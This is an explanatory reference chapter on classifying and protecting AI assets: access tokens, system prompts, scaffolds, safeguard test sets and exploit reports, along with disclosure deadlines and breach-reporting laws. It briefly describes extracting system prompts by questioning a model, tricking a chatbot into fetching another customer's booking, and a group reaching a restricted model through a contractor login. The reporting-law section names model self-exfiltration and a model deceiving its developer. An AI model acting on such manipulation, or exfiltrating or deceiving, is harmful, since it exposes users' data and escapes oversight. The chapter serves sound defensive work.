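RAND set security levels for weights, and two years later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended them to what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights matter because they save so much computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

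RAND's definition includes scaffolds and prompt formats because they can improve what a finished model does. It excludes raw data and the models themselves. Exploit reports also fall outside it, since they describe software flaws rather than ways to improve AI. Access tokens appear only as a means of reaching other assets. For example, a thief might use an exposed password to reach a research document.

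Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are harder to keep in one place. A company can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, which rules out many attacks. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these. A small insight can also be very valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

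Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them taken from the report on weights. The six they added include recruiting former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of staff in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human spying, which technical controls alone can't stop.

The five insight levels match the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier report. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal sensitivity labels and divides research into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. Level 5 bans remote work on the most sensitive insights and includes living quarters on site. A company could hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

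RAND leaves companies to decide which insights deserve which level. It suggests six properties to consider:

- how large and complex the insight is
- how many people need access to it
- where it is kept
- whether outsiders can work it out from the product
- how widely it applies
- how long it stays valuable

The list doesn't cover whether the owner can revoke the asset, because nobody can revoke an idea. But this is one of the most important things to know about an access token.

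### Do prompts and exploit reports resist centralisation?

RAND's argument applies to only part of a scaffold. The idea behind one, such as having a second agent check the first agent's findings, can be explained in a sentence, and an engineer who changes jobs takes it with her. But the code may run to half a million lines, as Claude Code's did, which is too much to memorise. If the scaffold runs on the company's own servers, the company can guard the code much as it guards weights.

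Central storage does little to protect a system prompt, because anyone who uses the product can question the model about it. Nobody can memorize millions of customers' prompts, but those prompts pass through several companies on their way to a model, and each company may keep a copy.

The argument fits exploit reports best because the location of a flaw is easy to pass on. A report also does no good until it reaches the people who maintain the program, who often work elsewhere, whereas a company can keep a training technique to itself for years. However, a report has known recipients, so its owner can at least keep a list of them. It also eventually stops being dangerous, while a good idea may remain dangerous for many years.

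Centralisation has its own risks, as Mozilla found when an intruder got into its bug tracker.

Access tokens are the easiest assets to centralise, because a program can fetch a token from a secure store and use it without anyone needing to know it. Tokens end up on laptops and in public code mostly because it is convenient to put them there.

### What the standards list

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a European standard with almost the same wording, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Both require organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and to protect sensitive data "such as training or test data", which presumably includes a safeguard test set. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where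 training data or weights could be confidential, but neither document explains what is proportionate.

Both documents treat a system prompt as something to track rather than hide. They recommend that developers log every change to it, which helps a company notice tampering, and they allow developers to show the log to users. Both also require a public policy on how to report flaws, but they don't say how to guard the reports.

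RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is a guide to security controls for each stage of an AI system's life. Its introduction to the deployment stage, when customers start using the model, calls for well-protected APIs, but all 19 controls it lists for that stage are under the heading of model weights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more assets in a preliminary draft, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which aims to help organisations secure models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the draft also suggests inventorying APIs and keys. According to the National Law Review, the draft proposes priorities from 1 to 3. These apply to security outcomes in NIST's general framework, not to individual assets. A company could therefore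 learn from the draft that it urgently needs an inventory, but not which assets in it matter most.

In mid-November 2026, NIST was still reviewing public comments on the project now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST is also working on security controls for AI agents and on a guide to AI data centres that focuses on the computing environment, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes.

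### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already have a simple system, the Traffic Light Protocol, for marking how far recipients may share a report. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it.

| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
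| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The protocol suits exploit reports because a volunteer maintainer can understand it in a minute. But it depends entirely on trust. The label doesn't specify how the recipient should store the report, and a thief will ignore it. The protocol also doesn't help with access tokens, which people shouldn't share at all.

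### Five questions

The method and levels below are this reference's own. They are based on RAND's idea that an asset's properties should determine how closely to guard it, with revocation added as a further consideration.

1. How much uplift does the asset give, compared with what an attacker can already download or rent?
2. Can the owner revoke it?
3. How long does it stay useful if nobody revokes it?
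4. How many people must hold it?
5. Would the owner see its misuse?

The answer to the first question sets the starting level. An asset that gives no uplift is Public, and the owner can skip the other questions. A small uplift makes it Internal, and a large one makes it Restricted.

| Level | Who may have the asset |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Internal | Staff and contractors |
| Restricted | Named people who need it for their work |
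| Protected like weights | As few people as possible, with defences against the same attackers as for the weights |

The second, third and fifth questions together give an estimate of how long a thief would benefit:

**time a thief benefits = the shorter of (time to notice + time to revoke) and (time the asset stays useful)**

If the owner can't revoke the asset, only the second part counts. If the result is more than a month, the asset goes up one level. The one-month threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but companies usually get a bill for their AI use at least that often. The benefit may also outlast the asset, since a thief who finds flaws using a stolen login still knows about them after the login stops working.

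The number of people who hold an asset doesn't change the security level it needs, but it does affect whether that level is realistic. No company can protect an asset as strictly as weights if 500 people need a copy. It has to reduce either the number of copies or the value of each one, for example by capping how much can be spent with an access key.

| Asset | Uplift | Over a month? | Level | Reason |
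|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key with a low spending cap | Small | No | Internal | The cap limits the loss, and the bill shows it |
| Company API key with no cap | Large | No | Restricted | A thief can spend a fortune in hours, but the owner can cancel the key |
| Credential for a restricted model | Large | Yes | Protected like weights | The model has no public equal, and the thief keeps whatever it finds |
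| Published system prompt | None | Not needed | Public | Anyone can already read it |
| Internal scaffold | Small | Yes | Restricted | It is only somewhat better than free tools, but nobody can take it back |
| Safeguard test set | Small | Yes | Restricted | It shows where to look for gaps, and closing them takes time |
| Report with a working attack on an unpatched flaw | Large | Yes | Protected like weights | The attack works without a model until users install a fix |
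| The same report once most users have the fix | Almost none | Not needed | Public | Few targets remain, and the fix already shows where the flaw was |

The method also gives a sensible result for weights. A leading model's weights are rated at the top level, and their rating falls once an open-weight model is as good, though the owner may still have business reasons to keep them secret.

The "No" for the uncapped key assumes that a thief uses it heavily. If a spy used it sparingly, the uplift would be small and the time long, which also makes the key Restricted.

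Credentials for restricted models are harder to rate because they don't all unlock the same abilities. In Anthropic's test, the safeguards stopped most attacks under Defense Access but none under Red Team Access. A Defense Access login probably gives a small uplift over an ordinary account, which would make it Restricted. A Red Team login belongs at the top level. Up to 75 people in an organisation may have one, which is a lot for anything at this level, so a customer would be wise to apply for far fewer logins.

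The result depends heavily on the first question. A scaffold that finds zero-days much better than any public tool gives a large uplift, so it would move to the top level. A list of harmful requests that a company knows its filters miss would probably move up as well. Two careful people could disagree about either rating. The owner also needs to know what free tools can do to rate uplift properly, and those tools change every few months.

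Ratings need a review date, especially those for exploit reports. But the owner should not publish a report on the day the fix comes out. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Before publishing a working attack, the owner should have some evidence that most users have installed the fix.

### When harmless items combine

The method rates one asset at a time, but an attacker can combine several. Anthropic's way of naming its models would give no uplift by itself, so it would be rated Public. A contractor's login to a testing environment might be rated Internal. According to press reports, a few people on Discord used the two together to gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs at the top level.

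Documents that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, and governments have long dealt with this problem. A 2009 US executive order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals a sensitive connection that the separate facts don't. But someone has to notice the connection first. A company with 1,000 internal documents has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, which is too many to rate.

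An AI assistant can connect pieces of information much faster than a person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal information to staff who don't have permission to see it. An intruder who took over such an assistant could ask it how to reach the restricted model.

Working backwards from the few assets at the top level is more practical. For each one, the owner can list what an outsider would need to reach it, such as an address, a login and a connection to the right network. If outsiders could probably guess or buy all but one of these, the remaining one deserves a higher level than it would get on its own. In the Mythos case, this could have shown that every contractor in that environment needed only a guessable address to reach the model. However, this method covers only the routes that someone at the company thinks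 of.

### When secrecy delays the fix

Classifying an asset too strictly can keep out people who need it. Few staff need the weights, so a company can restrict access to them with little disruption, but restricting an exploit report may exclude the one engineer who knows how to fix the flaw.

In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre, a flaw that affected most modern processors. The chipmakers shared the details with a small group of large companies, which spent months preparing fixes. The flaw became public in January 2018, a few days before the planned announcement, and smaller cloud companies outside the group had to start work only then. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team either.

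An example with invented numbers shows how delay in fixing a flaw raises the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance each day of finding the flaw independently, and each person who holds the report has a 0.005% chance each day of leaking it. With *n* holders and *T* days until the fix, the chance that an attacker learns of the flaw before it is fixed is 1 − (1 − 0.002 − 0.00005*n*)ᵀ.

| Who gets the report | Holders | Days until the fix | Chance that an attacker learns of the flaw first |
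|---|---|---|---|
| Three security managers | 3 | 90 | 18% |
| The engineers who know the code | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| A large mailing list | 1,000 | 15 | 55% |

If only the three managers know about the flaw, a leak is unlikely, and most of the risk comes from attackers who find the flaw independently. Telling 17 more people cuts the total risk by two-thirds because the fix arrives 70 days sooner. Telling the mailing list saves only another five days and makes a leak very likely.

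The result depends on how often other people find the same flaw. If the rate were only 5.7% a year, as Ablon and Bogart estimated before AI searches were common, the managers would face a risk of about 2.8% and the engineers about 2.3%, so secrecy would add little risk. As more people search for flaws with AI, keeping a report from the engineers becomes more dangerous.

For most reports, then, "as few people as possible" should mean everyone who can speed up the fix and nobody else. An amber + strict label fits this rule because a maintainer can show the report to a colleague without asking the sender's permission. Under a red label, the maintainer would have to ask first.

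The sender can also split the report. Engineers usually need the flaw's location and an input that triggers it, but can often manage without the working attack, which could stay with two or three people at the top level. Splitting the report protects less than it once did, because a thief with a leading model may be able to build the attack from the rest. Even a report without the attack should therefore stay Restricted until most users have the fix.

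## How to protect the assets and respond to a leak

An asset's classification determines how closely staff should guard it, but the controls they need depend on the type of asset. Most controls on access tokens are designed to make a stolen copy useless quickly. Protecting prompts, scaffolds and exploit reports depends more on what the owner writes down and who gets a copy.

### Access tokens

An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it, while a short-lived credential stops working at a set time. A program gets a new credential every hour or so by proving its identity to a login service, often with a signed statement from the cloud platform it runs on.

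Attackers may still be quick enough to use a short-lived credential before it expires. GBHackers (2025) reports an experiment in which the security company Entro Labs published working Amazon keys on sites such as GitHub. Attackers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. After 17 minutes, a one-hour credential could have 43 minutes left, while a key that its owner replaces every seven days could have almost the whole week. An intruder may also be able to request new credentials. Business Standard (2026) reports that the attacker in CrowdStrike's case from May 2026 started with a long-term key and then obtained temporary credentials. Short lifetimes therefore help little if a long-term key that can create new credentials is still in use.

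A company can also bind a credential to one device. The user's laptop creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a security chip that won't release it. The provider links the credential to the public key and accepts only requests signed with the private key, so a thief who copies the credential from the browser's files can't use it on another computer. The same method works for programs that run on servers. Binding would make many of the session tokens that infostealers collect useless, but it doesn't stop malware that sends requests from the victim's own laptop.

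Google recommends phishing-resistant login for every cloud console, according to Infor.pl. With this kind of login, a hardware key signs a message that includes the address of the website requesting it, so the real site rejects a signature meant for a fake one. Six-digit codes lack this protection because a victim can type one into a fake site. However, a hardware key protects only the login. Help Net Security describes a group that set up a fake portal for AI users and tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token. The visitors had already logged in, so a hardware key wouldn't have helped, though binding the token to their devices might have.

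Narrow permissions limit what a stolen credential can access. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) explains that new Google Cloud keys worked by default with every service switched on in the same project, so keys for website maps also gave access to Gemini. A key restricted to maps would not have worked with Gemini. Google recommends separate keys for each model, so that the key for a simple chatbot can't be used with the most expensive model.

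Many companies keep their providers' keys in one gateway program and give staff keys that work only at the gateway. This leaves fewer valuable keys on laptops but makes the gateway a more valuable target. In one of Google's cases, the intruder exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to turn an ordinary gateway key into an administrator's.

Companies mostly discover a theft through alerts on unusual use. Spending alerts miss the tiny requests thieves use to test keys, but an alert on the first request to a model the company has never used can catch even a single test. Mandiant advises defenders to watch for changes to AI accounts and services, since an intruder may switch on a service the company never wanted. A spy who used a stolen key sparingly, and only on a model the victim already used, would probably set off none of these alerts.

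Contractors need separate accounts that expire with their contracts, and a separate environment that can connect only to a short list of models. Someone working there who guessed another model's address, as the Discord group apparently did with Mythos Preview, couldn't connect to it. But contractors will often have to ask for more access, and someone has to remember to remove it.

### What faster revocation saves

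The cost of a stolen token depends on how fast the thief spends and how long the token works:

**loss = spending per hour × hours until revoked**

In the Google and Mandiant case, the thief ran up a bill of nearly $1 million in just under eight hours. At a constant rate, that would be about $125,000 an hour, so revoking the key after 30 minutes would have cut the loss to about $62,500, or 6% of the total.

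Thieves don't always spend at a constant rate. In CrowdStrike's case, nearly 200,000 requests went through in the first two minutes. At the average rate in Google's case, that many would have taken more than three hours. If a thief spent half of the $1 million in the first ten minutes, the loss would still exceed $500,000 even if the key were revoked after 30 minutes. A limit on requests per minute helps even before anyone notices the theft.

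Spending alerts help only if somebody acts on them. The three-person Mexican company lost $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. An alert set at $360, twice its usual monthly bill, could have gone off within 13 minutes if the billing figures were up to date. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* notes that Google AI Studio users can set quotas on requests per minute or per day, while Google Cloud budget alerts only notify the customer. A small company therefore needs the quota more than the alert when its developers are asleep.

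A stolen credential must not be able to change the limit. In the case ITmedia reported, the intruder asked for a higher quota of AI chips. TechRadar reports that another intruder got around rate limits by creating and deleting accounts while watching the victim's billing page. A limit therefore has to cover the whole organisation, and only an administrator with a separate login should be able to raise it.

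A spending cap enforced by the provider firmly limits the bill, but not the harm. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost an average of $1,279 per working attack. At that price, a thief could get three attacks from a key with a $5,000 cap, and might need only one. Reading the victim's data can cost almost nothing. Someone with a valid Google key can read uploaded files and cached data as well as run up charges, according to Truffle Security findings reported by The Hacker News. A thief who reaches the cap may also shut down the company's own service.

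There is little research on where to set these limits. Zhou and colleagues found that only 13.3% of 120 studies of AI services dealt with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability.

### Prompts and agent software

A developer can keep credentials out of a system prompt by giving them to a tool instead. Suppose the shipping company adds a booking chatbot whose prompt mentions only a lookup tool. When the model calls the tool, software on the company's server checks which customer is logged in, uses the database password and returns that customer's booking. The model never receives the password, so nobody can extract it from the prompt. Somebody may still trick the model into requesting another customer's booking, so the software has to check the customer's identity.

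A company can test a prompt or scaffold by asking what it would have to change if it published the text tomorrow. Internal addresses, for example, don't belong in the text. Code that runs on customers' laptops is effectively public from the day of release, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests. A company with a much better scaffold than its competitors can run it on its own servers and send customers only the results. Safeguard tests should be stored separately so that a leak of the product's code doesn't expose them too.

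Keeping secrets out of ordinary requests is harder, because an AI agent may send any file it reads. A company can run a scanner that replaces anything resembling a key with a placeholder before a request leaves its network. Scanners recognise common key formats but often miss ordinary passwords. Blocking the agent from opening folders that contain credentials also helps. ITmedia reports that AI tools often store keys in plain text in their own settings files.

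The provider's stored logs determine how many old prompts an intruder can take:

**days of prompts exposed = days the provider keeps them + days the intruder stays**

An intruder who spends five days inside a provider that keeps prompts for 90 days gets 95 days of prompts. With a seven-day limit, the intruder gets 12 days, and with no storage, five. The no-storage case matches what Dragos found when intruders copied live requests marked Zero Data Retention.

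Deleting logs sooner makes it harder to investigate misuse, which is why Anthropic requires most verified security customers to let it keep their data. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store this data in cloud systems they control. Their data would then no longer be in one large collection on Anthropic's servers, but each company would have to protect its own.

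Before choosing a hosting firm, a customer should find out which company runs the model, whether it forwards requests and how long each company keeps them. The firm may give wrong answers without lying. Novita's customers had no reason to expect that a configuration mistake was sending their requests to MiniMax. A customer can run a small version of Dragos's test by putting a fake key in a few prompts and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. The absence of an alert is only weak evidence that the prompts are safe, since a thief may read them without trying the key.

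### Who gets an exploit report

If the owner separates the working attack from the rest of an exploit report, the attack should be stored elsewhere and fewer people should be able to read it. Each reader should use a personal account, so that the owner can see who opened the file and remove one person without affecting the rest. Someone also needs to check the access records, because the intruder in Mozilla's bug tracker used a trusted person's login for at least a year.

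An AI coding tool can also create a copy of the report. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports. He adds that maintainers use AI tools to write fixes. A maintainer who pastes a secret report into such a tool sends it to the tool's provider, which may store it. Running a model on the maintainer's own computer avoids this, though it may write worse fixes.

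Sharing an exploit report with too few people can delay the repair. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic used to require Project Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with outsiders, including regulators and open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

After most users have installed the fix, recipients should delete their copies of the working attack. The owner may keep one for testing later versions of the program. Setting a deadline works better than a request, because people forget, but copies can still remain in old emails and backups. The test that often accompanies a fix may contain the exact input that triggers the flaw, so developers can hold it back until most users have installed the fix.

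### Proving a finding without revealing it

Someone who finds a flaw may want proof that they knew about it before anyone else published it. Anthropic uses a cryptographic hash for this, SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a code of 128 characters. The same document always produces the same code, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code.

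As Anthropic explains, the process has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a record of the flaw, including its location, description and severity rating.
2. It calculates the record's hash and publishes only the hash.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the record.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of that record and compare it with the one Anthropic published earlier.

If the record's hash matches the published one, Anthropic can't have invented the finding or changed its severity rating since publishing the hash. The record also contains a separate hash of the file that proves the flaw is real, so Anthropic can publish the description without releasing the working attack and still show later which file it had.

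Publishing a hash is safe only if outsiders can't guess the document. If a record contained only one of 20 types of flaw and one of the 40 million lines in the Linux kernel, there would be 800 million possible records. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. Anthropic's records also contain long descriptions and the hash of the proof file, which makes guessing impractical. A finder with a very short record can add a long random number to it before calculating the hash.

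The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw. The ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it first listed the hash, according to Anthropic. An outsider's dated copy of the ledger is better evidence. The hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or that nobody else knows about it.

Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Google's security research team, Project Zero, publicly names the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the disclosure deadline. This lets the public see how long a vendor takes to respond. Attackers also learn which program to search for the flaw, though they would probably search the most popular programs anyway.

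### Deadlines and embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a report private until a set date, when the fix and the announcement come out together. Linux distributors have long used a private mailing list for this, with a maximum embargo of 14 days. If the details leak, the group normally publishes at once, because keeping the report private would then help only the attackers.

Other finders set a deadline so that a vendor can't delay forever. Under its 90+30 policy, Google Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 days to install it. In November 2026, both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines.

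| Date of the report | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Early 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 60 days from 2 February |
| From 3 January 2028 | No further change announced | 30 days |

Anthropic argued that a 90-day disclosure deadline made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that a flaw one model can find is now likely to be found by another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether the deadline should depend on severity. Project Zero doesn't allow more time for minor flaws because it thinks attackers are just as likely to find them as serious ones. That may be right, but minor flaws let attackers do less damage, so giving overworked maintainers longer to fix them seems reasonable.

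The teams also give users different amounts of time to install a fix before publishing the details. Project Zero now publishes them 90 days after its report, so users may have only a day to install a fix that arrives on day 89. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before it publishes full technical details. It can give a maintainer who is making progress on a fix another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days, which can be extended by another seven.

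The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. He seems to have a point, given the numbers from Anthropic's search. If the 4,458 unfixed flaws were spread evenly across the 680 projects, each project would have between six and seven. A volunteer who fixed two a month would need more than three months. If every flaw had a 30-day deadline, most would become public before they were fixed.

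Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends them a large number of reports, and includes a suggested fix where it can. Pacing helps maintainers, but flaws stay open while their reports wait to be sent. It would make sense to first report the flaws that are easiest to find and most damaging, since attackers are most likely to have found these already.

Deadlines are also less strict in practice than in policy. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being published. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue. The extra time may protect users while maintainers catch up, but a vendor that expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

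### The first day after a leak

| What leaked | First hour | Rest of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Revoke it at the provider | Find other keys the thief created and list what the model returned |
| Customers' prompts | Stop the leak and identify the customers | Warn them, so that they can cancel every credential in their prompts |
| Scaffold | Cancel any credentials in the code | Look for flaws that outsiders could now find |
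| Safeguard tests | Watch for requests that probe the known gaps | Start closing the worst gaps |
| Exploit report | Tell the people working on the fix | Prepare a workaround and look for attacks |

Menow's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out that a stolen key keeps working until somebody cancels it at the provider, even after the company replaces it in a program's settings. The company should also block the affected account from creating new keys and save its logs before the intruder can delete them.

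Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while to find every way in before closing any of them. This makes sense when the intruder is a patient spy, who might otherwise leave quietly and return through another account, but it makes little sense when a thief is spending $125,000 an hour. A company can often reduce the loss while it watches by cutting the request limit to almost nothing, although a careful intruder will notice.

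Once the token is revoked, the company has to find out what the thief asked the model. If the model described flaws in the company's own software, the thief still has those descriptions. The company then has to deal with an exploit report leak, which is harder to contain than a stolen token.

Nobody can revoke a stolen report, so the only complete remedy is to fix the flaw before the thief uses it. The owner may need to show the report to more engineers, which adds little risk once it has been stolen. Anthropic's policy shortens its deadline to seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw, but doesn't specifically mention stolen reports. The owner would do well to use the seven-day deadline anyway, because the first sign of exploitation may be a successful break-in.

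Users may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature while engineers work on the fix. Announcing this option also alerts other attackers that the feature has a flaw, but that risk is probably worth taking if the flaw is serious and a thief already has a working attack. The announcement needn't say exactly where the flaw is.

The organisations that use the software then have to install the fix. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced its fixed patching deadlines with a risk score, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Unlike a fixed deadline, a score can in principle take a leak into account.

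### Which leaks companies must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of leading AI models to report "critical safety incidents". These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other reportable incidents are catastrophic harm, injury after a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

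New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was much broader. It covered "unauthorized access" to the weights and, separately, "unauthorized use of a frontier model", if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Amendments in 2026 replaced most of this with definitions close to California's, but New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

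The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code requires an initial report within five days of a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody has been hurt. A theft of weights by a foreign government would therefore be reportable under the code, but not under the Californian definition unless it led to injury or catastrophic harm.

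| Law or code | Would the Mythos Preview case have been reportable? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Whether using a model counts as access to its weights, though nobody was hurt either way |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Possibly, if it had been in force | Whether the access showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not, if it had been in force | The same as for SB 53 |
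| EU code | Possibly | Whether the breach was "serious" and whether the model was on the EU market |

The 2025 New York text fits the case best because the group clearly used the model without permission. The group reportedly used it to build websites, which is weak evidence of critical harm. But Anthropic had withheld the model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws, so a regulator could reasonably have decided that any outsider's access raised the risk of such harm.

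It is more debatable whether the EU code covers this incident. The intruders took no weights, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that they got beyond the vendor's environment. Under the code, seriousness depends mainly on harm, but cybersecurity breaches are listed separately, which suggests that a breach can count before any harm occurs. Anthropic has signed the code, but Mythos Preview was available to only about 50 organisations at the time, and it isn't clear whether that put it on the European market.

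A definition that covered all unauthorised use would include every stolen API key for a leading model, and regulators would receive thousands of reports about unpaid bills. A definition limited to restricted models would avoid most of these reports and still include the Mythos case. None of the three sets of rules specifically mentions stolen scaffolds or exploit reports. European privacy law may require a report within 72 hours if stolen prompts contain personal data, but that rule is meant to protect the people the data describes and doesn't protect the systems an attacker could reach with a stolen password.

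The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' security claims using non-public information. The proposal covers thefts of user data as well as models. In the Mythos case, an auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could have checked whether the group only built websites.
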